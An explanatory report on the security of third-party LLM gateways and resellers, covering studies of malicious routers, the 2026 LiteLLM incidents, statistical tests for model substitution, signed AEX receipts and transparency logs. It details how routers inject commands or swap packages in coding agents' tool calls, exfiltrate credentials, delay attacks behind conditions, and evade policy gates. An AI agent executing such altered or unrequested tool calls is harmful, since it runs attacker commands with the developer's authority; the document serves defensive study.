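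An operator that keeps its promise not to log prompts has no records for a later intruder, a curious employee or a court to obtain. But the clinic can't check from outside whether the operator keeps that promise. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 resellers of model access, explains that such a service can store conversations and still return correct answers, so comparing answers can't reveal whether it stores conversations. A contract gives the clinic grounds to sue, and an auditor can inspect the system, but only as it is on the day of the audit. Keeping no records also makes it harder to find out afterwards which prompts an intruder read.

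Access approval requires an employee to get permission from the customer or a colleague before opening a system that holds customer data. The permission usually expires after a few hours, and the system records its use. This can stop a dishonest employee who acts alone and uses the normal route. It doesn't restrict the people who administer the approval system or an intruder who enters through a software flaw.

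### When the reply is a command

When software acts on a model's reply, people may have no chance to notice a change, as a doctor might notice a wrong dose in a letter. An AI agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests. The model requests each action in a tool call, a structured instruction to do something such as run a command, install a software package or edit a file. Xie and colleagues note that a coding agent's tools run on the developer's machine, so a tool call has the same authority as the developer. If a gateway replaces the command in a tool call, the agent runs the replacement.

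In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu and colleagues describe four ways in which a malicious router can exploit this position:

- Payload injection: the router rewrites a tool call so that the agent runs the attacker's command. The format stays valid, so the agent sees nothing unusual.
- Dependency-targeted injection: the router replaces the name of a software package with the name of a malicious one. The package comes from the usual public registry, so a filter that checks only web addresses lets it through. It can also stay on the machine after the customer stops using the router.
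- Conditional delivery: the router behaves honestly until a certain condition holds, such as a number of requests or a type of project.
- Secret exfiltration: the router changes nothing and copies passwords, keys or other private material from the traffic.

To test whether existing agents would notice, the researchers built a proxy that carries out all four attacks and sent 1,000 requests per attack through each of four agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the paper, reports that none of the four checked whether a reply had changed on the way. Altered commands arrived in a valid form every time, and altered package names 99.6% of the time. These figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed, because a permission prompt or a sandbox on the user's machine might still stop the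 command.

### A test of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues then looked for these attacks in real services. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free routers from public communities. For each router, they registered an account and connected a coding agent in a sandbox. The agent worked on programming tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and handling files. It executed every tool call it received, while the sandbox monitored for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second agent classified the suspicious cases as harmless rewriting, possible attacks or confirmed attacks.

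The researchers also planted decoy credentials in the traffic and monitored whether anyone used them. The decoys included keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the private key of a wallet containing a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| The router hid the attack behind a condition | 0 | 2 |
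| Somebody used a decoy AWS credential after it passed through | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody took money from the decoy wallet | 0 | 1 |

The theft from the wallet was less than $50. A router counted as injecting code only if it changed a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or package, so the first row excludes harmless format changes.

One of the two routers with conditions began its attack only after 50 requests. The other attacked only projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent ran commands without asking its user. A customer who tried either router for ten requests would have found nothing wrong. Other routers in the sample may have had conditions that the tests never met, so nine is the minimum number of malicious routers.

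The credential figures are harder to interpret because a router may buy its access from another router, which may buy from a third. In one example from the paper, a developer's request passes through a Taobao reseller, a larger reseller and OpenRouter before it reaches the company that runs the model. Each intermediary can read the whole request, but the developer knows only about the first. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that any link in such a chain could have leaked the decoy AWS keys. Any link could also have been responsible for the stolen Ethereum. The use of the keys shows that somebody on or behind the route took them, but it doesn't prove that the router's operator did.

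### How honest routers become part of the problem

Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues examined routers whose operators may not have been malicious. In one, the researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups popular with router operators. Other people used the key to generate 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens, and their traffic included more than seven Codex sessions. In at least one session, the researchers could see several other credentials. They couldn't always tell whether the key had been picked up by a router operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain. In each case, the people at the end of the chain didn't know that their prompts were passing through a stranger's account.

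In the other experiment, the researchers set up deliberately weak relay servers across 20 web domains and another 20 internet addresses. The servers received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, and other operators later routed real users' traffic through them. They handled about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and replies, including 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. Those sessions exposed 99 credentials.

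In all 440 sessions, whoever controlled the relay could have inserted commands. In 401 of them, the user had told the agent to run commands without asking, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to hide anything. The researchers kept only totals and hashed data. The experiment shows that a customer learns little by checking the company it pays if that company buys access from somebody else.

### What cheap resellers can tell an enterprise

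About 2% of the routers in the main test injected malicious code, but this is not an estimate for gateways in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language markets and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers. The study didn't test enterprise services, invitation-only services, OpenRouter or LiteLLM. *The Cost of Proxies* calls it a convenience sample from the part of the market most likely to cause trouble. Only 28 of the routers were paid, and one of those was malicious, so the true rate even among similar sellers could be from about 0.1% to 18%.

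An enterprise gateway usually has a named company behind it, with provider contracts and a reputation to lose, which are good reasons to expect a lower rate of deliberate attacks. But they don't change what the gateway's software can read and alter, so the study's findings about what gateways can do apply to enterprise gateways better than its percentages do.

In a different sample, Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 replies. They tested 20 resellers that accepted credit cards or PayPal, had English websites and required a deposit of no more than $15. They asked for code and installation instructions in two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart. If the replies were independent, the rate of confirmed additions would be below 0.09% with 95% confidence. The researchers caution that this isn't a limit on all malicious content. Their requests contained no secrets or long histories,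 and they never ran any tools, so the tests might not have triggered a conditional attack like those Liu and colleagues found.

The researchers did find that four resellers returned tool calls in the first round although the request had forbidden them. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one service. The calls named a dummy tool, and none appeared in the second round. The researchers couldn't tell whether the reseller, the model or a translation between formats had caused them. Whatever the cause, an agent that executed every tool call it received would have gone beyond what its user had allowed.

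Some resellers also reported unusually high token counts. Two reported 4,416 input tokens for a question that OpenAI counted as 36, and five reported surpluses of roughly 4,200 to 60,000 tokens on identical requests. A reseller might have added a long hidden instruction or simply reported the wrong number. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, where the customer had paid for the extra tokens.

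Wu and colleagues also compared resellers' answers to factual and reasoning questions with those from the official service. Seven of the ten cheaper resellers differed for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This gap between the price groups could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). In the worst case, a model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official version. The reseller could have substituted a cheaper model or changed the instructions or settings.

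### Checking replies before acting on them

Customers can defend themselves to some extent without the router's help. Liu and colleagues tested three methods on artificial examples that they generated themselves.

The most effective defense was a policy gate on the customer's machine, which stops commands that download from unapproved addresses or install unapproved packages. It blocked all 500 altered commands and all 500 altered package names, and wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless commands. Packages need their own approved list because a malicious package can come from an approved address. An attacker who knows the rules can still get around them by placing harmful code at an approved address, or by first leaving a script on the machine for a harmless-looking command to run. The gate stopped none of these attacks in a test.

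Anomaly screening gives each tool call a score based on features such as risky command patterns and random-looking text. It caught 89% of plain attacks but only about half of those that changed package names or waited for a condition. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, so an agent that made 300 harmless calls in a day would produce about 20 false alarms. Users tend to stop reading alarms that are nearly always false. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method caught 43.5% of plain attacks and almost none of those that changed package names.

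The remaining method is a log on the customer's side that records each request, the reply, the router's address and a hash of the reply. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes. After an incident, the log helps the customer work out which sessions used the bad router and which credentials to replace, but it doesn't prevent anything.

A later experiment suggests that the policy gate's perfect score overstated its effectiveness. For *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each into three programming tasks. An approved list of addresses and packages stopped only 31% to 44% of them, depending on how the router disguised the change. Many of the 400 calls edited or created files, and a list of addresses is little help in catching a deliberate bug in a line of code. Of the calls the list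 blocked, 30% to 44% were harmless.

Fu and colleagues also had a second model review each tool call before it ran. This stopped 39% to 64% of the attacks, depending on the reviewer and the disguise. The reviewer connected directly to its provider, so the router couldn't tamper with the review. Some of the agents have a built-in review feature, but it lacks this protection because it sends its requests through the same router. None of the permission settings that the researchers tested in the four agents stopped any attacks. Claude Code's planning mode, for instance, forbids changes only through an instruction to the model, which doesn't affect tool calls that the router inserts.

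A user might not notice a successful attack. In tests with four models, the share of programming tasks that the agent completed fell by 1 to 7 percentage points.

All these defences check whether a tool call looks safe, because the customer has no original to compare it with. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their replies, but found no major provider that did so for tool calls. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* also argues that detection alone cannot solve the problem, and that users, routers and providers will each need an incentive to adopt any remedy.

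### Secrets leave with the request

Checks on a reply cannot protect a secret in the request. When an agent reads a configuration file and sends its contents to the model, any password in the file reaches the router first. The router can copy the password, forward the request unchanged and return the model's exact answer. The policy gate then receives a harmless command, the anomaly screen receives ordinary text, and a provider's signature would be valid. The customer can tell from the log that the password went through the router, but not whether anyone kept it.

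The only dependable way for customers to protect themselves is to send less data. Developers can keep credentials out of the files an agent reads, limit what each credential permits, and replace any that have passed through a router they no longer trust. The clinic can replace names and birth dates with placeholders on its own computers and restore the originals when the letter comes back. This is safer than having the gateway do it, because its operator never sees the originals. But the model needs the symptoms and treatment to write the letter, and in a small town, a rare disease may be enough to identify the patient.

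### The LiteLLM incidents

An intruder can take control of a gateway even if its operator is honest. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway that companies can run themselves, had several serious security problems in 2026. Fu and colleagues put its downloads from Docker Hub, a library of packaged software, at more than 240 million.

On 24 March, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they searched the machine they were installed on for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, then encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The company believes the attack began with a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner in its release process, that had exposed credentials. Liu and colleagues instead attribute it to an attack that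 tricks an installer into fetching the wrong package, but LiteLLM was closer to the events.

FutureSearch's team was the first to report the malicious release to PyPI. In *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), they found that the release also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. The owner's account soon closed the public discussion of the problem on LiteLLM's page, and hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with spam. This led FutureSearch to suspect that the attacker also controlled the owner's account.

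Sources disagree about how long people could download the packages. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. An alert from NHS England Digital puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the software before 16:00 that day to check their systems. The NHS alert adds that the malicious code ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

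The attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service or users of its official Docker image, which fixes the exact version of each component. The company replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate and rebuilt its release process. It also began to sign its Docker images so operators can check that an image came from LiteLLM. The total damage is unclear. *The Package Registry Layer* (Hayes, 2026) reports more than 2,500 affected companies and 78,330 exposed secrets, but these figures cover the attackers' whole campaign.

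Later incidents didn't require anyone to install a malicious package. In April, attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM's database queries within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. They needed no password, only network access to a vulnerable gateway.

A tenant can also gain the operator's powers. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let a user with the lowest default privileges become an administrator and run code on the server. Anyone with the law firm's login, including a thief, could therefore read every prompt, including the clinic's. LiteLLM has fixed the flaws, but its administrators can still run code on the server by design, because they can register tools that the gateway starts as local programs (The Hacker News, 2026). Anyone with an administrator's password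 can therefore take control of the gateway.

Obsidian Security also demonstrated an attack on a developer who was using Claude Code through the compromised gateway. The developer typed only "hello", and the gateway's altered reply gave the researchers control of the developer's machine. Attackers had already exploited a related flaw in LiteLLM, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in June.

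In August, LiteLLM disclosed that any user with a valid login could make the gateway send its provider credentials to a server of the user's choice. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* explains that the gateway checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check missed settings nested inside other fields. The flaw let callers obtain the provider keys that credential brokering is supposed to keep from them. Fixed versions had been available since 9 August, about two weeks before the announcement.

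Many operators don't take even basic precautions. Nearly one in ten LiteLLM gateways on the public internet still accepted the default administrator key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). In September, the cloud security company Wiz reported further flaws in LiteLLM, including one that let an attacker bypass the login. Wiz also set up decoy servers and recorded attacks on LiteLLM and attempts to extract credentials from running AI systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*.

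An operator can make such attacks harder by pinning every component to a specific version, installing security updates quickly and replacing default keys. A firewall that lets the gateway connect only to its approved providers and internal services would have blocked the address where the March packages sent stolen secrets. It would also have blocked most of the destinations that a user could have chosen through the August flaw. The firewall wouldn't stop an intruder inside the gateway from changing a reply, because replies have to leave through the connection that the customer opened.

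## Signed receipts and public logs in place of hardware attestation

A clinic that receives a letter through a gateway can't tell from the text which model wrote it or whether anyone changed it on the way. Without the gateway's cooperation, the clinic can test the service by comparing many of the gateway's replies with the real model's. Auditors have already found serious discrepancies this way. The clinic can also ask the provider or the gateway to sign a record of each exchange.

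### An audit of unofficial model services

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without documenting how they reach them, often in countries where the model companies don't operate. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by conferences or journals. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the paper was finished.

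The researchers tested three resellers in depth between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses where a service offers one model). The largest gap was in medicine, where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each reseller.

The models were then tested with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

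These 11 failures are good evidence that something differed, but weaker evidence of what the resellers supplied. In four cases, the tool identified a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, which a cheating reseller would have less reason to provide. In two others, it matched endpoints advertised as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, although they scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 in a mathematics competition. A model that small could hardly do so well, so the tool probably identified the wrong substitute. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a model's identity without proving it, and doesn't establish the operator's intent.

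An endpoint can also pass the identity check but perform badly. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, including the versions that failed the medical questions. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut its reasoning budget to save money. Price had no detectable relation to the loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

### Statistical tests of which model answered

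The substitutes listed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) include completely different models, smaller models from the same family, fine-tuned variants, and quantised copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Because a model's replies vary from one request to the next, an auditor has to compare distributions of replies.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model, with distribution $P$, and from the suspect service, with distribution $Q$, and tests whether $P = Q$. The similarity $k(y,y')$ of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. For each prompt, the test estimates

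$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')$$

If the models are the same, replies from different sources resemble each other as much as replies from one source do, and the test result is close to zero. A test's power is the probability that it flags a service that has changed the model. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each.

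In a controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, this test missed 18.7% of substitutions and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.7% of the time. LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. At LLMmap's false alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints in the audit should have failed by mistake. However, the trial had only three honest and three dishonest endpoints, and it didn't vary the hidden instructions and settings that a real reseller might change.

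A cheaper test works even for models whose weights are secret. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases it on models' tendency to favour certain answers when asked to pick a random number, letter or colour. The test puts five such questions to a service 50 times each and uses a chi-squared test to compare the answers with a stored record from the official service. The 250 requests cost less than five cents. For the four advertised models studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time when the service either always or never used the real model.

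To make the official record, the auditor has to send another 5,000 requests to a trusted endpoint. The test also can't distinguish a different model from the right model with a hidden instruction or changed settings. A reseller could recognise the five questions and send only those to the real model.

Resellers can also cheat on only some of their ordinary traffic. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a service that sends, say, one request in ten to a cheaper model. Honest services differ in their settings, so a fair test has to tolerate those differences and can easily miss a few substituted replies. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, adapted versions of both Gao and colleagues' test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had no statistical power. The latter test ranks each reply among replies that the auditor generates with their own copy of the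 model, usually 100 per prompt according to *DiFR* (2025).

API-TAIL instead measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. For the token at position $t$, let $s_t$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, $H_t$ the expected value of that number and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. The score of a reply is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

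The probabilities depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. API-TAIL picks the temperature that brings the total of the scores closest to zero. This corrects for most differences between honest configurations, because they shift the scores of all replies together. Replies from another model remain as outliers. The test counts replies with $z > 3$ and flags the service if there are more than honest configurations normally produce.

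The test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, and its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest endpoints. But in one experiment, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. The auditor needs the model's weights to calculate the scores, so the test can't check closed models such as Claude or GPT.

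Zhou and colleagues define what a customer would ideally want to verify, which they call service integrity. If $M^*$ is the model in the contract and $S$ is what the service really runs, then for every request $x$ in the customer's workload,

$$D\big(S(x), M^*(x)\big) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad c(S,x) = \pi\big(\tau_S(x)\big)$$

The first condition limits the distance $D$ between the two distributions of replies. The second requires the charge $c$ to match the published price $\pi$ for the tokens used. The clinic can use statistical tests to estimate $D$ from a sample and learn that a service is probably cheating, but not to find out who wrote a particular referral letter or whether somebody changed the dose in it.

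### How AEX signs one exchange

A signed receipt deals with individual letters. In Guan (2026), in *AEX*, the provider or gateway adds a signed object to its normal reply and leaves the rest unchanged. Whoever signs is the issuer. An exchange that arrives in one piece works as follows:

1. The clinic adds a field to its request that asks for a receipt. The field can contain a random number $N$ (a nonce) and a rule $B$ that selects which parts of the request the receipt covers. The clinic can also mark the receipt as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error.
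2. The clinic and the issuer each put the selected parts of the request, $R_B$, into canonical form. Requests are in JSON, a text format in which the same content can have different spacing, field order and spellings of numbers. A published scheme, JCS, reduces these to a single form so that both sides hash the same bytes.
3. Each side computes the request commitment, where $\Vert$ joins two strings:

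$$r = \text{SHA-256}\big(\texttt{AEX-REQ-V1} \,\Vert\, \mathrm{JCS}(B, R_B, N)\big)$$

4. The issuer computes the output commitment from the reply $O$:

$$o = \text{SHA-256}\big(\texttt{AEX-RESP-V1} \,\Vert\, \mathrm{JCS}(O)\big)$$

5. The issuer signs $r$ and $o$, together with its own name and the nonce, and attaches the result to the reply.
6. The clinic recomputes $r$ and $o$ from its own copies, fetches the issuer's public key and checks the signature. It also checks that the issuer is on its list of trusted signers.

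The last check is essential because anybody can publish a key. Without it, a malicious gateway could change the reply and sign the new version itself. The labels at the start of each hash stop an attacker from presenting a hash made for one purpose as if it were made for another.

The clinic chooses which fields to cover because gateways often add harmless ones, such as a tracking number. It can cover the whole request, everything except named fields, or only named fields. The third option also records which of those fields are absent, so if the clinic lists the field for tools but sends none, and a gateway adds a tool, the provider's $r$ will differ from the clinic's. A gateway can change any field outside the selection without affecting the receipt, so the clinic should at least cover the model's name and the messages.

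### A streamed letter in three chunks

Most chat services send a reply in small chunks as the model writes it. A separate signature on each chunk would not show that one was missing, so AEX links the chunks in a hash chain. Let $h$ be SHA-256. The chunk $C$ that arrives in position $i$ has the hash

$$H(i, C) = h\big(\texttt{AEX-CHUNK-V1} \,\Vert\, i \,\Vert\, \mathrm{JCS}(C)\big)$$

The chain starts from the request and takes in one chunk at a time:

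$$c_0 = h\big(\texttt{AEX-STREAM-V1} \,\Vert\, r \,\Vert\, e\big), \qquad c_i = h\big(c_{i-1} \,\Vert\, H(i, C_i)\big)$$

Here $e$ is the commitment to the request as the issuer processed it, which equals $r$ if nobody rewrote the request. After the last of $n$ chunks, the issuer signs $c_n$ and attaches the receipt to that chunk.

Suppose the provider sends the clinic this text in three chunks:

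- $C_1$: "The patient is allergic to penicillin."
- $C_2$: "Give 250 mg of clarithromycin"
- $C_3$: "twice a day."

The provider signs $c_3$. A dishonest gateway then changes 250 mg to 500 mg (turning $C_2$ into $C_2'$), drops a chunk, or does both.

| Chunks that reach the clinic | What the clinic computes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1, C_2, C_3$ | $c_3$ | Matches the signed value |
| $C_1, C_2', C_3$ | $h(h(c_1 \Vert H(2,C_2')) \Vert H(3,C_3))$ | Tampered |
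| $C_2, C_3$ | $h(h(c_0 \Vert H(1,C_2)) \Vert H(2,C_3))$ | Tampered |
| $C_2', C_3$ | $h(h(c_0 \Vert H(1,C_2')) \Vert H(2,C_3))$ | Tampered |
| $C_1, C_2$ | $c_2$, with no final receipt to compare it with | Cut short |

If the gateway drops the allergy warning, each later chunk moves forward one position, so every later hash changes. The gateway can calculate the chain for the altered letter, but it can't produce the provider's signature on the result. Removing the last chunk also removes the receipt.

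The clinic discovers the change only when the stream ends. A doctor can wait for the check, but an AI agent that runs commands as they arrive may act on a false one first. AEX therefore allows signed checkpoints partway through a stream, each covering all the chunks so far. If the connection drops later, the clinic still knows which part of the text is genuine.

### When the gateway has to rewrite

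A gateway that translates formats or masks personal details has to change the request, so the provider's hash can't match the clinic's. AEX lets the gateway declare the change in a transform receipt, which contains the commitment before and after the change, a label for the policy applied, and the gateway's signature. If several gateways make changes, their receipts form a chain from $r$ to $e$. Every receipt in the chain uses the same nonce and the same selection of fields, so no gateway can narrow what is covered.

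AEX handles changes to replies in a similar way. The provider signs the original reply, and each gateway that alters it signs commitments to the reply before and after the change. AEX forbids checkpoints in this case because they describe part of the original stream, but the clinic receives an altered one.

The clinic can't inspect the intermediate versions because it sees only their hashes. In one of Guan's examples, a proxy labels its change "normalize-openai-chat/v1". A gateway could insert an instruction to recommend a particular drug and give that change the same label, and every signature would still be valid. Guan acknowledges that AEX doesn't prove that a permitted change is correct, reasonable or minimal. A gateway could reduce the doubt by returning the provider's original reply along with its own version. The clinic could then hash the original, check the hash against the provider's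 signature and compare the two texts.

### Measurements from a prototype

Guan built AEX in TypeScript with one gateway, two proxies and a simulated provider on a single computer. The software passed all 60 of its automated tests, which included altered and incomplete replies. A separate benchmark timed the gateway's receipt checks, with 20 runs in each of five situations. Verification succeeded in all 100 runs.

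| Situation | Median time to check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 0.50 ms |
| Streamed reply with a checkpoint | 0.84 ms |
| Request rewritten by two proxies | 0.95 ms |
| Rewritten reply, sent in one piece | 0.71 ms |
| Rewritten reply, streamed | 1.49 ms |

These times are negligible compared with the seconds a model usually takes to answer. The streamed replies took about 243 milliseconds in total, but 240 of those were pauses Guan inserted deliberately. The benchmark used no real model or internet connection, so it shows only that the calculations take little time. It didn't test how AEX would perform under heavy traffic, or whether independently written versions would agree on every hash.

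Getting providers to sign is probably a bigger obstacle than speed. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls, and a receipt signed only by the gateway can't protect the clinic from the gateway itself.

### Honest and dishonest signers

A valid receipt proves that whoever holds a certain key signed a link between a particular request and a particular reply. How much the clinic can conclude from it depends on whether the signer is honest:

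| Claim | If the signer is honest | If the signer lies |
|---|---|---|
| The signer returned this reply to this request | True | The signer has committed itself to this account, which may be false |
| Nobody changed the reply after the signature | True | True |
| The advertised model wrote the reply | True only as far as the signer knows | Unsupported |
| No hidden instructions influenced the reply | Not covered | Not covered |

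Guan explicitly states that it does not prove which model weights were used or that no hidden prompts were added. The reply usually includes a model name, which the signature covers along with everything else, but the signature shows only that the signer stated that name. An honest gateway that buys from a dishonest reseller will unknowingly sign a substitute model's reply. A dishonest provider can run a cheaper model, put the expensive model's name in the reply and sign it.

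A signed receipt has some value as evidence even if the gateway lied in it. If a wrong dose harms a patient, the gateway can't later claim that it sent a different letter, unless it can show that somebody stole its key. If two receipts from the same signer contradict each other, the clinic can show both to a court or to other customers. This may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it is less useful against an anonymous reseller that can close and reopen under another name.

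An intruder who controls the gateway can also make it sign false receipts. A signature shows which key signed a receipt but not which code used the key, and a gateway needs something like an enclave to link the key to specific code.

### A log that the operator can't quietly rewrite

Receipts help the customers who hold them, but an operator can still give an auditor a different history or replace old records. A public append-only log makes both much harder. The operator might record hashes of its receipts there, or each version of its data-protection rules.

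The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Its specification comes from the IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force. Each log is a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of entries into one hash. The log first hashes each entry $d_i$, then joins the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left:

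$$L_i = h(\texttt{0x00} \,\Vert\, d_i), \qquad \text{parent} = h(\texttt{0x01} \,\Vert\, \text{left} \,\Vert\, \text{right})$$

The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The operator signs the root and publishes it.

Take a log with seven entries, $d_0$ to $d_6$, and write $N_{0\text{–}3}$ for the hash that covers entries 0 to 3. If $d_3$ is the clinic's record, the clinic can check that the log contains it without downloading the rest. The log supplies $L_2$, $N_{0\text{–}1}$ and $N_{4\text{–}6}$, and the clinic calculates upwards:

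$$L_3 \;\rightarrow\; N_{2\text{–}3} = h(\texttt{0x01} \Vert L_2 \Vert L_3) \;\rightarrow\; N_{0\text{–}3} = h(\texttt{0x01} \Vert N_{0\text{–}1} \Vert N_{2\text{–}3}) \;\rightarrow\; \text{root} = h(\texttt{0x01} \Vert N_{0\text{–}3} \Vert N_{4\text{–}6})$$

If the result equals the signed root, the record is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. It grows very slowly with the size of the log and needs only about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries.

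A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the clinic saved the root, $N_{0\text{–}3}$, when the log had four entries. When the log has seven entries, the operator supplies $N_{4\text{–}6}$, and the clinic checks that hashing $N_{0\text{–}3}$ and $N_{4\text{–}6}$ together produces the new root. If the operator had changed $d_1$ in the meantime, the new root would be computed from a different $N_{0\text{–}3}$, and the operator could not produce a valid proof without breaking the hash function.

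This works only if someone other than the operator keeps the old roots. If the operator has the only copy, it can rebuild the whole tree and sign a new root. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses a similar tree to record the descriptions of tools that a language model may run, and its guarantee against undetected changes also depends on preserving and exporting the roots.

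### Catching an operator with two logs

An operator can get around both proofs by keeping two logs, which engineers call a split view. Suppose the operator shows the clinic a log stating that the gateway masks patients' names before forwarding a prompt, but shows the law firm's auditor a log with a different rule. Each customer's proofs still succeed, because the operator only adds entries to each log and never changes or removes old ones.

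The clinic and the auditor can detect the fraud by comparing signed roots. Two different roots for a log of the same size, both signed by the operator, prove that the operator showed them different records. If the logs have different sizes, the operator cannot supply a consistency proof between them. The IETF calls such comparisons "gossip" but doesn't define a method, and two customers of a gateway may never be in contact.

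Witnesses make the comparison for them. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness is an outside party that receives each new signed root and adds its own signature only if the root is consistent with those it signed before. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, that signature means that, at the stated time, this was the root of the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen. One witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but detecting a split view takes several, because an operator could show different versions to different witnesses.

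Customers can therefore require signatures from at least $q$ of $M$ witnesses. If two conflicting versions of the log each have $q$ signatures, at least $2q - M$ witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With 15 witnesses and a threshold of 10, at least five would have to be dishonest or compromised. With a threshold of seven, the operator could show each version to a different group of seven honest witnesses and get enough signatures for both.

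This calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. The network that transparency.dev describes had 15 devices with custodians around the world, but one team was responsible for all of them, and it would like other organisations to run their own. Software can also miscount the evidence. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a program that was supposed to require evidence from several logs but counted entries rather than distinct logs, so one compromised log could meet the requirement alone.

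Standards for this kind of record-keeping are still being developed. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published on the IETF's standards track, sets out a general design for logging signed statements. An earlier draft, the IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2024), uses "receipt" to mean a proof that a log contains a statement, rather than a receipt for a request and its reply. The IETF draft *CLL* (2026) describes a setup closer to a gateway's, in which the party that writes the entries also runs the log and outside witnesses check it. Another individual IETF draft would put signed records of AI agents' actions in such logs.

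A log cannot show what its operator never entered. Certificate Transparency reduces this problem by having the log return a signed promise to include each submission within a fixed time. Customers can ask for an inclusion proof after that time, and a missing entry is evidence that the promise was broken. A gateway could make the same promise with each receipt, but the clinic would have to keep its receipts and check them.

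Witnesses don't read the entries, so a consistent log can contain false statements. The operator could record that it masks patients' names without actually masking them. If it secretly copied prompts to another server, it would leave that out of the log.

### A receipt doesn't hide the prompt

A receipt does not keep the clinic's consultation notes confidential. The gateway still decrypts the notes, whether it or the provider signs the receipt, and it can keep or sell them while returning an accurate receipt for every letter.

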